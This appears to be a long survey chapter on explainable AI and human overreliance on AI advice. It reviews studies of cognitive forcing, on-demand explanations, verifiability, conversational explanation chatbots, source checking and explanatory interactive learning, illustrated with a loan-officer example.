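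Withholding advice is a kind of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they can use the advice or its explanation. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs make doctors pause before acting on a first impression. An officer who has already decided can compare the advice with his own decision, and may want to know why if the model disagrees. One who has to wait for the advice may form an opinion in the meantime. A button that reveals the explanation might have a milder effect of the same kind, since someone who asks for an explanation presumably means to read it.

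The effect of showing explanations only on request depends on what the button reveals. If it reveals both the recommendation and the reasons, the officer has to start without the model's advice. If the recommendation is already on the screen and the button only adds the reasons, the officer can accept the recommendation without clicking.

### Why an optional explanation may stay closed

Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, studied a tutoring program that gives students hints. They recruited students who scored low on conscientiousness and on need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking). Earlier research suggested that such students rarely ask for explanations but would benefit from them.

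Sixteen students could find out why they had received a hint only by pressing a button. Only seven did, and three of those went past the first page. Of the other nine, four saw no need for an explanation, three hadn't noticed the button, and two didn't want to be distracted.

Another 20 students got the first page automatically with every hint, and 14 of them opened further pages. They looked at explanations for an average of 34 seconds per hint, compared with 7 seconds in the group with the button. They also learned more, achieving 70% of the possible improvement from pre-test to post-test, compared with 20%. They tended to find the explanations more distracting and confusing, though that difference could be due to chance. The study did not test whether students rejected bad hints.

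Other users open explanations more often. In *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), 24 users of the same tutoring program opened explanations for three quarters of their hints on average. The time they spent looking ranged from under a second to more than two minutes per hint.

People don't always read explanations that are shown automatically. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out, once before and once after seeing an AI's suggestion, which usually came with an explanation. The researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong option in one explanation, and 87% of the participants who saw that explanation missed the instruction. In 45% of all cases, people made their final choice within five seconds.

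Participants spent about half as long on this step when the AI agreed with their first choice. In the case with the hidden instruction, it agreed with everyone. Spillner and colleagues concede that they hid the instruction too well. Still, the result shows a limit of making people decide first. Deciding first makes them think about the case, but if the AI then agrees with them, they have little reason to read the explanation, even though both are sometimes wrong.

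### Automatic explanations compared with requested ones

In *Explanation Provision Strategies in LLM-based Data Assistants*, Sîrbu, Schelhorn and Gnewuch (2025) had 96 people analyse data with a language model that gave explanations either automatically or on request. Explanations on request reduced extraneous cognitive load, the mental effort of dealing with how information is presented instead of with the task. Lower load was associated with higher trust and better performance.

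The last step is less certain than the first. The researchers randomly assigned the type of explanation, but they could not assign how much load people felt. People who are good at data analysis may both feel less load and perform better. Better average performance also doesn't show that people caught more of the model's mistakes.

*Influence of explanation design on consumer behavior in AI-based services* (Nizette, Hammedi and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on AI recommendations that varied how detailed the explanation was and whether it appeared automatically or on demand. Detailed explanations made people feel they understood more and gave them more assurance. The gain in perceived understanding was smaller when the explanation appeared on demand. The researchers suggest that control added to the information people felt they had to handle. Another possibility is that some people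 who had to request the details never did. The experiments measured perceptions and intentions to buy, so they can't show which arrangement helps people judge a recommendation.

The two papers are compatible. A user who leaves an explanation closed spends no effort reading it and learns nothing from it, so a button that shows explanations only on request can reduce both mental load and the benefit of detail.

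### Making people wait, ask or decide first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known test of cognitive forcing. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten.

A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to remove and was right in 75% of cases. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested removing the one with the second most. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and four replacements, with the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each.

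| Design | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| No AI | The photograph and the two lists |
| Simple explanation | The suggestion and explanation at once |
| Simple explanation with uncertainty | The same, plus the AI's confidence when it was unsure |
| Forcing: on demand | A button that revealed the suggestion and explanation |
| Forcing: update | The suggestion and explanation after a first decision, which they could then change |
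| Forcing: wait | The suggestion and explanation after 30 seconds |

Each participant used two randomly chosen designs and answered 12 scored questions with each. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, and neither did the two simple ones, so the researchers mainly compared the groups.

| | No AI | Simple explanation | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
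| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong choice of ingredient accepted | – | 64% | 48% |
| Whole swap right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Whole swap right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| AI's wrong swap accepted in full | – | 30% | 26% |

Making people wait for the AI's help, ask for it or decide before seeing it reduced overreliance on the AI's choice of ingredient from 64% to 48%. Overreliance on the AI's whole swap fell less, and that drop was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, these people still did much worse than people without AI.

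Forcing also failed to improve the overall results, apparently because it made people reject some good advice along with the bad. In 100 questions, the AI is right on 75. With simple explanations, people got 56 right, made up of 2 of the 25 where the AI was wrong and 54 of the 75 where it was right. They therefore accepted about 72% of its correct choices. The same calculation for forcing gives about 67%, though both figures are rough because they come from rounded averages. Forcing did make people more selective, as the gap between how often they accepted correct and wrong choices grew from about 8 points to 19. Even so, someone who accepted every suggestion would have removed the right ingredient 75 times.

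Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the poorest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The average ratings support this only weakly. On a five-point scale, people rated forcing designs as more complex than simple explanations (2.95 vs. 2.64). They also trusted them slightly less (3.72 vs. 3.91) and liked them slightly less (3.62 vs. 3.78), but these two differences were not significant. Correlations provide stronger evidence, because when the AI was wrong, performance was higher where trust and liking were lower and where people found the task harder. A company that chose its interface by customer ratings would probably drop the forcing designs.

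### People who enjoy thinking

The researchers also split participants at the median score on a short questionnaire about need for cognition, because they worried that a design which demands effort would mainly help people who like effort and already do well. The upper half performed better overall, making 44% of swaps correctly compared with 23% in the lower half.

| When the AI was wrong | Upper half, simple | Upper half, forcing | Lower half, simple | Lower half, forcing |
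|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| AI's wrong choice accepted | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Whole swap right | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

Forcing helped both halves find the right ingredient, by 21 and 17 points. For the whole swap, only the half who enjoy thinking more improved significantly. This doesn't establish that they benefited more, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another without the two effects being measurably different. They also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the simple ones, while the other half rated both about the same. Stricter forcing might therefore be more acceptable to people who don't enjoy thinking than a designer would expect.

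### When a check is worth making

Accepting advice without checking it is not always lazy. Suppose the bank's model is wrong in 10% of cases, and each wrong decision costs 5, in units that combine money, time and effort. An officer who accepts everything loses 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 per case on average. A perfect check that costs 1 would prevent that loss but cost twice as much, so it isn't worth making. A perfect check that costs 0.3 is. In general, a check pays if

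cost of the check < chance of an error × cost of an error × share of errors the check catches

A check that costs 0.3 but catches only half the errors saves 0.25, so it is no longer worthwhile.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people roughly weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit, though not consciously. An explanation should then reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. If reading the explanation takes as much work as the task, people may as well trust the AI or ignore it.

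They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some versions, it also highlighted its path, which crossed a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

| What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of the maze | The highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, but not in small or medium ones |
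| Form of the explanation | Written directions ("left, up, right") led to more overreliance than the highlighted path |
| Visibility of the mistake | When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer |
| Payment for each correct answer | Overreliance was lower at $0.50 than at $0.01 |
| Price of an explanation | People gave up more of their reward for an explanation in harder mazes, and for a highlighted path than for written directions |

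The written directions contained the same route as the highlighted path, yet they reduced overreliance no more than showing the AI's answer alone. The effect depended on how much work it took to compare them with the maze. The result with the blue path comes from only 15 people, but it fits this account because people can check an obvious mistake with almost no effort.

The maze experiments also suggest that easy checks and cognitive forcing may help different people. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected the effect of explanations in the largest mazes to depend on need for cognition, but found no evidence that it did. In the medium mazes, an unplanned analysis suggested that explanations reduced overreliance more among people who enjoy thinking less. A clear explanation reduces the effort these people have to make, whereas forcing increases it.

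According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, forcing works by raising the cost of simply relying on the AI. In the bank example, suppose a compulsory wait costs the officer 0.8, and he can use the wait to do most of a check that would otherwise cost 1.

| Arrangement | Total cost if he accepts | Total cost if he checks |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation that is hard to check | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Explanation that is easy to check | 0.5 | 0.3 |
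| Hard to check, with a compulsory wait | 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 | 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 |

Both the clear explanation and the wait make checking the lower-cost option. But the clear explanation reduces the officer's total cost from 0.5 to 0.3, while the wait doubles it to 1. The wait would reduce his mistakes, but he would still have good reason to dislike it.

The calculation changes if someone else bears part of the loss. If Ana suffers most of the harm from a wrong refusal and the officer loses only 1, his average loss from accepting without checking is 0.1 per case. Even the quick check is then not worth his time, although it is still worthwhile once Ana's loss is counted. This might justify a bank imposing a compulsory wait.

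Errors are also rarely spread evenly. Suppose 20% of files are unusual and the model is wrong on 40% of them, but on only 2.5% of the rest. The overall error rate is still 10%. Accepting the advice now costs 2 on average for an unusual file, so a check costing 1 is worthwhile, but only 0.125 for an ordinary file. This is the best argument for explanations on request, because an officer can ask for one only when he needs it, though he gains nothing from the choice if he can't recognise unusual files. Buçinca and colleagues suggest having the system predict where forcing would improve the decision and use it only there.

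### Explanations as something to verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. For example, finding a way through a maze can take a long time, but checking a highlighted path is quick. Many problems in computer science also have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check.

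Most explanations don't let the reader check the AI's answer. Highlighted words in a film review show what influenced the AI, but not whether the review is positive. A reader may accept a wrong answer because the AI's reason is plausible, or reject a right one because the reason is bad. On this view, an unfaithful explanation that lets someone check the answer is more useful for a single decision than a faithful one that doesn't.

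Verification can also be partial. If a path crosses a wall, that path is wrong, but another may lead to the same exit. To check which of three exits is closest, the user would need the shortest path to each, not just a path to one. In Ana's case, an officer can check whether she missed two payments but not whether she would repay the loan, because that hasn't happened yet.

For the same reason, Fok and Weld object to judging reliance only by outcomes. Two loan applicants can have identical files and get the same recommendation, but only one repays. Judged by outcomes, an officer who followed the advice both times relied on it appropriately once and inappropriately once. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether he followed the AI when it was more likely to be right than he was.

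Fok and Weld's evidence is a table of 29 earlier results. They look for complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. All five results in which explanations allowed verification showed it. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence were enough without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allow verification after the results were public, and knowing that an explanation had worked could have made it seem easier to check.

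Buçinca and colleagues kept the explanation the same and changed only how people reached it. When the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient 27% of the time with cognitive forcing, compared with 8% with simple explanations. This suggests that verifiability is not all that matters. The explanation was partly verifiable, because it listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised. Anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have noticed that one was missing, but hardly anybody benefited from this with simple explanations.

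Fok and Weld's claim still holds as stated, because it concerns complementary performance, and people with the forcing designs still did worse than the AI alone. But an explanation that allows verification achieves little if nobody looks at it. The forcing designs may also have worked without the explanation, just by giving people time to judge the photograph themselves. Buçinca and colleagues had no group that waited or decided first and then saw a suggestion without an explanation, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of having that time.

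Another objection, made in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), is that forcing still gives people reasons for only one option and no help with the alternatives. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) describes a design that leaves out the recommendation and gives only a relevant fact, such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat", which people must use to reach their own decision. At Ana's bank, the screen could show her missed payments and her repayments without recommending a refusal, although the choice of facts would still favour refusal.

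### Forcing with language models, and over time

The evidence for cognitive forcing with language models is mixed. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft from a language model. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Participants rated how ready the work was, then later rated it again and wrote feedback. Between the ratings, one group identified the assumptions behind steps in the plan, another considered what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

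The group that looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors and the what-if group missed the most, and only these two groups differed significantly in overreliance. The paper concludes that looking for assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively, but that group did not differ significantly from people who did no exercise. Participants rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either alone, although the combination didn't measurably reduce overreliance.

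A further analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the main one. In it, looking for assumptions halves the odds of accurate feedback compared with no exercise. People also appear more accurate on flawed plans than on sound ones, the reverse of the main analysis. The further analysis probably modelled the odds of inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback by mistake. If so, it would support the exercise, but only a corrected analysis could confirm this.

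*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three kinds of forcing did not reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. The paper also cites a study in which people relied less on an AI's wrong answers when it gave partial solutions than when it gave no explanation, and least when it gave complete solutions. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, since a complete solution is easier to check than one with gaps.

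Little is known about whether the effect lasts. The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues took about 15 minutes, and the one by Ghosh and colleagues about an hour. In medicine, *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* reports that doctors who used such a tool reasoned better in interviews, but a randomised trial did not confirm the benefit. The trial's researchers could not tell whether the tool had failed or participants had not properly engaged with it when nobody was watching.

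The tutoring study suggests that people pay less attention to explanations with repetition. Students looked at the automatic explanation for about 5 to 40 seconds the first few times, and for 5 seconds or less from the fourth time on. Some of that decline is sensible, because parts of the text stayed the same from hint to hint. But a loan officer who has to enter a decision before every recommendation could learn to click anything just to see the advice, and an hour-long experiment might be too short to show this.

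## Follow-up questions and requests for further evidence

A button can only open an explanation that the designers planned, but if Ana can ask the bank's software questions, she decides what the explanation is about. She might ask why her loan was refused, or what would happen if she borrowed less, and the software can answer both by examining the model. She might also ask for evidence, meaning information she can check without relying on the system's explanation of its decision, such as the bank's record of her missed payments.

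### From a question to a calculation

Software that explains a classifier in conversation matches the user's question to an explanation method, runs that method on the classifier, and puts the result into words.

| Ana's question | Method | Calculation | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What counted most?" | SHAP | Estimate each feature's share in her score | "Your missed payments, which took off 9 points" |
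| "What would have got me the loan?" | Counterfactual search | Find the smallest change that reverses the decision | "No missed payments" |
| "What if I borrow €9,000?" | What-if | Run the model on the edited application | "You would score 44, which is still too low" |
| "How does income affect scores?" | Partial dependence plot | Vary income for many applicants and average the scores | "Each extra €100 a month adds one point" |

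*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) matched questions about loan applications to these four types of method and to a decision tree.

The matching can go wrong without anyone noticing. "How much does my income matter?" could be answered with Ana's share for income (−5 points), the effect of an extra €100 (+1 point) or the income she would have needed (€3,600). Each reply is correct, but Ana may not realise if it answers a different question from the one she meant.

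Preset questions avoid this problem. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) used them partly because free text would have required processing around 40,000 phrases for a new dataset. Language models make free text much easier to handle, but they can write an answer without matching the question to a method or running anything.

### Fluent answers with no calculation behind them

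Suppose Ana types "Why did you turn me down?" and a language model replies, "Mainly because your income is low." Ana lost 9 points for missed payments and only 5 for her income, but the reply sounds reasonable because lenders care about income. The model could have written it from her file alone, as with the bank's one-sentence rationale, and Ana can't tell from the wording whether the software ran SHAP first. Even if it did, the model may have added details that aren't in the result. Showing the calculated shares beside the reply would let her compare the two.

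Some follow-up questions can be answered without running an explanation method. Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, collected 397 questions that people asked about explanations of image classifiers. Most concerned basic ideas in machine learning or how the explanation methods work. A language model can answer a question such as "What do the colours in this heatmap mean?" from general knowledge, because the answer is the same for every picture. But the software has to recognise when a question is about the output of the model being explained, and run a method before answering it.

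General-purpose chatbots often have no separate explanation method. When a user asks why an answer is right, the chatbot writes more text in support of it. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that this text may not faithfully reflect how the chatbot produced the answer.

### A dashboard and a chatbot with the same explanations

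He and colleagues tested whether conversation itself makes a difference. Their 306 participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, once before and once after seeing a model's advice. The model was right 70% of the time. Each participant belonged to one of five groups of 61 or 62 people:

- The comparison group saw the advice without an explanation.
- The dashboard group could open any of the five explanation methods in its own tab.
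- One chatbot group reached the same five methods by clicking on preset questions.
- Another used a version that steered them back to the three features they had named as reasons for their first decision.
- The last group could type anything to a chatbot based on GPT-4, which chose among the five methods and elaborated on the results.

| | Advice only | Dashboard | Preset chatbot | Steering chatbot | GPT-4 chatbot |
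|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Relative self-reliance | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Minutes spent | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

He and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in understanding or trust between the chatbot and the dashboard, so their results don't support their abstract's claim that the chatbot improved both. *Interactive Model Explanations for Greater Intelligibility* (Aishwarya, 2023), a master's thesis from the same project, also reports no significant difference between the two interfaces in understanding, trust or reliance. The thesis covers 245 people, the same number as in the four groups without GPT-4, so it apparently reports the same data rather than a second experiment.

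The clearest effect was overreliance. People whose first answer was right were much more likely to switch to the model's wrong answer when they had any of the four explanation interfaces. Only the preset chatbot improved relative AI reliance over advice alone, and that result was borderline. The ratios are rough because each person saw only about three wrong recommendations. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, and every group did worse than the model alone.

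People who used the GPT-4 chatbot kept their correct answers least often, significantly less often than people with the dashboard. They were also the worst at naming the features that most influenced the model. Their trust scores were no higher than those of the other groups with explanations, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed the problem. He and colleagues suspect that more fluent conversation strengthens the illusion of explanatory depth, though they did not test this directly. They added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up, so it may differ from the other groups in ways besides its interface.

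The dashboard and the preset chatbot gave people nearly the same information, since both gave access to the same five methods. People took about 50% longer with the chatbot, with no measurable benefit.

### Choosing questions, and talking to an expert

Mindlin and colleagues did find a benefit when they compared letting participants choose from preset questions with giving them a written report of all the answers at once. Participants learned how a model predicts whether somebody earns more than $50,000 a year, then predicted its output for people they had seen before the explanations. Those who had chosen questions did better (p ≈ 0.004), although they didn't feel they understood the model better.

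This result is compatible with the Delft result, because a dashboard with tabs also lets people choose one explanation at a time, whereas the report showed everything together. Choosing what to read, or not having to read the rest, may matter more than whether the explanations look like a conversation. Picking a question is also easier than setting the parameters of a counterfactual search, and setting parameters brought no such gain in the experiment by Kölmel and colleagues.

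The benefit is less certain than it looks from the p-value, because the analysis includes only 107 of the 200 people recruited. Mindlin and colleagues excluded, among others, anyone who justified a prediction with an irrelevant feature planted to catch inattention. Some of those people may have paid attention but learned little, and removing them could distort the comparison. The experiment also measured only whether people could predict the model's output, not whether they could recognise its mistakes.

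Among the people who chose questions, those who improved most tended to ask first which features mattered most and then what would happen if one of them changed. Those who improved least were more likely to start by asking about single features. Both groups rated the single-feature answers as the least useful, even though the people who improved most had used them the most. A designer who removed the lowest-rated question might therefore remove the most helpful one. However, each group had only 15 people, and people who were better at the task may simply have asked better questions.

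Zhang and colleagues tested what free conversation could achieve if the answers were good. They asked 120 participants to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers. All three gave the same labels to the test pictures, so participants could tell them apart only by their explanations. Half the participants then discussed an example with a human expert they believed was a chatbot, while the others studied the same kind of explanation alone for 15 minutes.

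| Best classifier chosen | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, with conversation | 38% | 53% |
| LIME, reading alone | 37% | 40% |
| Heatmaps, with conversation | 82% | 92% |
| Heatmaps, reading alone | 81% | 79% |

Conversation helped, but it also supplied information that the readers never got. Zhang and colleagues had chosen pictures for which the better classifier had the more sensible explanation, so people who understood the explanations could find the right answer. Trust in the explanation methods also rose, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. Greater trust could do harm on other pictures, where a poor classifier might have a sensible-looking explanation. The experiment shows what a knowledgeable person can teach in conversation, but not whether a language model would do as well.

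### Asking for sources instead of more explanation

Follow-up prompts don't necessarily correct a wrong answer. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. The participants then retried the same questions with suggested follow-up prompts, such as "Explain step by step" or "I think you are wrong. Try again". In 44 of 47 cases they submitted the same answer. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

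Sources seemed more useful. In 11 cases people answered correctly although ChatGPT had answered incorrectly, and in seven of those they had checked sources. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and a participant who had first accepted its answer found the mistake by reading a source.

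In the main experiment, 308 people each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a language model that was wrong on half of them. Some responses contained only an answer, and others added an explanation, three links to web pages as sources, or both.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Would ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer |
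|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 65.3% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 27.6% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 47.1% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 25.6% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both correct and wrong, while sources made them accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. People given an answer with sources but no explanation were right 52.6% of the time overall, compared with 44.5% for people given the answer alone. Both figures are low because Kim and colleagues picked questions that most people get wrong. This probably also explains why people given the answer alone accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones.

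The last column shows that about two thirds of people wanted to ask a follow-up question when a wrong answer came without support, but little more than a quarter did when it came with an explanation. An explanation can therefore discourage the questions that might expose a mistake, which matters for any system that relies on users to ask for more.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and only 45 opened one in all four tasks that offered links. When the model was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not click. People who click may be more careful, so the sources may not account for the whole difference. Even the people who clicked accepted most wrong answers, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

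People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, accepting 69.7% of these answers compared with 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. One contradictory response claimed that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, making Brazil's share about half. But only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and Kim and colleagues had not added them deliberately, so the difference may partly reflect those three questions.

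A follow-up question can reveal a contradiction. In the preliminary study, ChatGPT dated Tesla's first car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant noticed, asked about individual facts in three more rounds, and got the right answer. Asking "Are you sure?" and accepting a yes would have achieved much less, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

### Putting the evidence on the same page

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people eight claims to fact-check. Each claim came with an AI's verdict and two documents that opened on the same page to make checking easier. Nearly two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Easy access is one likely reason these results differ from those of the experiment with web links. Participants also had a different task, which was to decide whether to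 use the AI's verdict or do more research.

They used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. This gap is much wider than in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, but the documents may not account for all of the difference, because the tasks were also very different. Everyone could open the documents, so the study had no comparison group without access to them.

Explanations reduced checking here too. Without written explanations, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had them. Those two groups used about as many wrong verdicts as the other groups, so reading less didn't measurably harm their decisions. Some people may have learned enough from the explanation and one document.

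*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that people who trusted an AI less used its evidence more, a finding that apparently comes from this experiment. The correlation was weak (r = −0.29), and trust accounted for about 8% of the variation in the use of evidence. People who trusted the AI more also reported using the explanations slightly more (r = 0.26). Warren and colleagues measured trust after the task, so distrust may have led people to check the evidence, or checking it may have led them to distrust the AI.

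The researchers removed the names of the documents' publishers to keep familiar names from influencing participants. Participants tried to guess how reliable a document was from its style, and some treated statistics as a sign of quality. People therefore can't always judge the evidence they can open. To decide whether a figure is right, they may need to know who published it and how the publisher obtained it.

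### Linking a number to the steps that produced it

In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) connect each number in a chatbot's answer to the calculation behind it rather than to a web page, which can't confirm a claim about a company's own data. An agent analyses the data with a fixed set of tools, and the software records every step and result in a table. The chatbot links each claim to an entry in that table, and users can point at the claim to see the entry.

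In one example, a chatbot reports that 31.3% of an online shop's users abandon their purchase between the cart and the checkout. This could mean 31.3% of all visitors or of those who had put something in the cart. The recorded steps show that the software selected visitors from South Africa on mobile devices, of whom 67.3% added an item and 36% reached the checkout. The 31.3% is the difference between these two figures, so it is a share of all the selected visitors. About 47% of those who had added an item left before the checkout.

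The software has to run a calculation before the chatbot can cite it, which addresses the problem of fluent but unsupported answers. The user can check the arithmetic and see which visitors the result covers. But the language model still chooses which steps to run and which result to cite, and the user can't tell from the panel whether the original data are accurate.

Law and colleagues tested the links in two experiments with 90 people each. In the first, people tended to rate claims as more accurate with links than with no explanation. Every claim was correct, so the links could have helped people judge the claims or just made them more willing to believe them. The second experiment included wrong claims, and people rated these as less accurate with links than with program code or no explanation.

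The second result is more encouraging, but it concerns a fact-checking tool that marks wrong claims in red. Participants may have followed the tool's verdict instead of checking the steps themselves. The experiments also measured accuracy ratings, not what people would do with the claims.

### Evidence for and against the user's own idea

In all the systems described so far, the AI gives an answer and the user then asks about it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller proposed reversing the order. The user suggests a hypothesis, and the software gives evidence for and against it without recommending a decision. Miller calls this evaluative AI.

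Suppose Ana's loan officer thinks she could manage a loan of €9,000. The software might show that the smaller loan would lower her repayments and that she has held her job for two years, but also that she has missed two payments and already repays €700 a month. He could then ask about refusing her or lending the full €15,000. The software makes no recommendation that he could accept without thinking, but he could still overlook an option he never thought to ask about.

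This proposal inspired the steering chatbot in the experiment by He and colleagues. After participants named the three features behind their first decision, the chatbot told them how those features figured in the model's explanations and suggested exploring one of them further. Neither trust nor reliance differed significantly between this chatbot and the ordinary preset one.

This was only a partial test, because participants still saw the model's recommendation. The chatbot also mainly told them how the model used the features they had chosen, which isn't evidence that the applicant would repay. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, explanations with arguments for and against an AI's answer made people more cautious, but those explanations also began with a recommendation.

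A direct test would give two groups the same evidence and show only one a recommendation. Researchers could not use the reliance ratios to compare the groups, since people can't follow or reject advice they never received. Researchers would have to compare how often each group decided correctly and how long it took.

### How often people ask

Researchers tell participants in experiments that they have something to judge, while everyday users decide for themselves whether to question an answer. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message, from two collections of real conversations. In about three quarters of the pairs, the user was replying to something that could be checked. Users questioned the answer in 28.7% of these replies.

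The 28.7% figure combines replies that dispute or correct the answer with replies that ask for a source, the grounds of a claim, or simply confirmation, as in "Are you sure?" Requests for evidence are only part of the second group, so they must make up less than 28.7% of replies. The records don't show who clicked on a link or looked something up elsewhere, and they leave out people who read an answer and wrote nothing more. Users had shared the conversations publicly or agreed to contribute them, so the conversations may not be typical.

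The answers gave people little to check. A software search found references to research, reports, experts and similar authorities in 31.9% of answers, or about 21% after correcting for false matches, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The saved records may have lost links that users could see at the time, but chatbots still seem to mention authorities far more often than they link to them.

Some users questioned answers much more often than others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users questioned at least 70.6% of the answers. These conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) or information (12.4%) than when they wanted help with writing (5.2%). A user troubleshooting a computer can often try the advice and see it fail, but someone reading a polished paragraph may have no reason to suspect that a fact in it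 is wrong.

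## Rejecting an explanation to change the model

When Ana's loan officer forbids the bank's software to mention missed payments, he gets a different explanation of the same score. Some systems instead use his objection as training data, so rejecting an explanation changes the model and its decisions on files he has never opened. This is called explanatory interactive learning, in which users correct a model's explanations as well as its answers.

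### How CAIPI turns an objection into training data

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, introduced the term along with a method called CAIPI. It starts with a few labelled cases and a large pool of unlabelled ones, and repeats four steps:

1. The software picks a case from the pool, usually one that the current model is unsure about.
2. The model predicts a label, and LIME finds the few features that influenced the prediction most.
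3. The user sees the case, the prediction and the explanation, and corrects the label, the explanation or neither.
4. The software adds the case to the training data, along with any extra examples it has made from the correction, and retrains the model.

| Prediction | Explanation | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Nothing |
| Wrong | Assumed to be wrong too | Gives the right label |
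| Right | Wrong | Marks the features that should not count |

In the last row, the model predicts the correct label from the wrong features. A user who could only correct labels would have nothing to correct, so the model would go on using those features.

Suppose a bank trains a model on four old loans (again invented).

| File | Missed payments | Applied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Online | Defaulted |
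| 2 | Yes | Online | Defaulted |
| 3 | No | At a branch | Repaid |
| 4 | No | At a branch | Repaid |

By coincidence, everyone who had missed payments applied online. A model that looks only at missed payments gets all four files right, but so does one that looks only at how people applied. More files with the same coincidence would not help the software choose between them.

Let m be 1 for missed payments and −1 for none, and let c be 1 for an online application and −1 for one at a branch. The model's score is

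s = a · m + b · c

where 1 means default and −1 means repayment. File 1 requires a + b = 1, and the other three files require exactly the same. Training could therefore end with a = 0 and b = 1, a model that considers only how people applied.

An officer opens file 1 and reads "will default, because the application came in online". The prediction is right, so she keeps it but marks the online application as irrelevant. CAIPI copies the file, changes that one feature and keeps the label. The copy describes somebody who missed payments, applied at a branch and defaulted, which requires a − b = 1. Together with a + b = 1, this gives a = 1 and b = 0, so the model now ignores how people apply. It now predicts repayment instead of default for an online applicant with no missed payments.

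Teso and Kersting call such a copy a counterexample. It teaches the model that a change should not affect the output, unlike a counterfactual, which shows a change that reverses the output. Real models fit their data only approximately and features can take many values, so CAIPI makes several copies for each feature the user marks. It fills in the feature with random values or with values from other cases that have the same label.

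The copy is a made-up loan, and its label rests on the officer's belief that the feature doesn't matter. The method therefore applies a correction even when it is mistaken. If she had wrongly marked missed payments as irrelevant, the copy would have required −a + b = 1, and the model would have kept a = 0 and b = 1.

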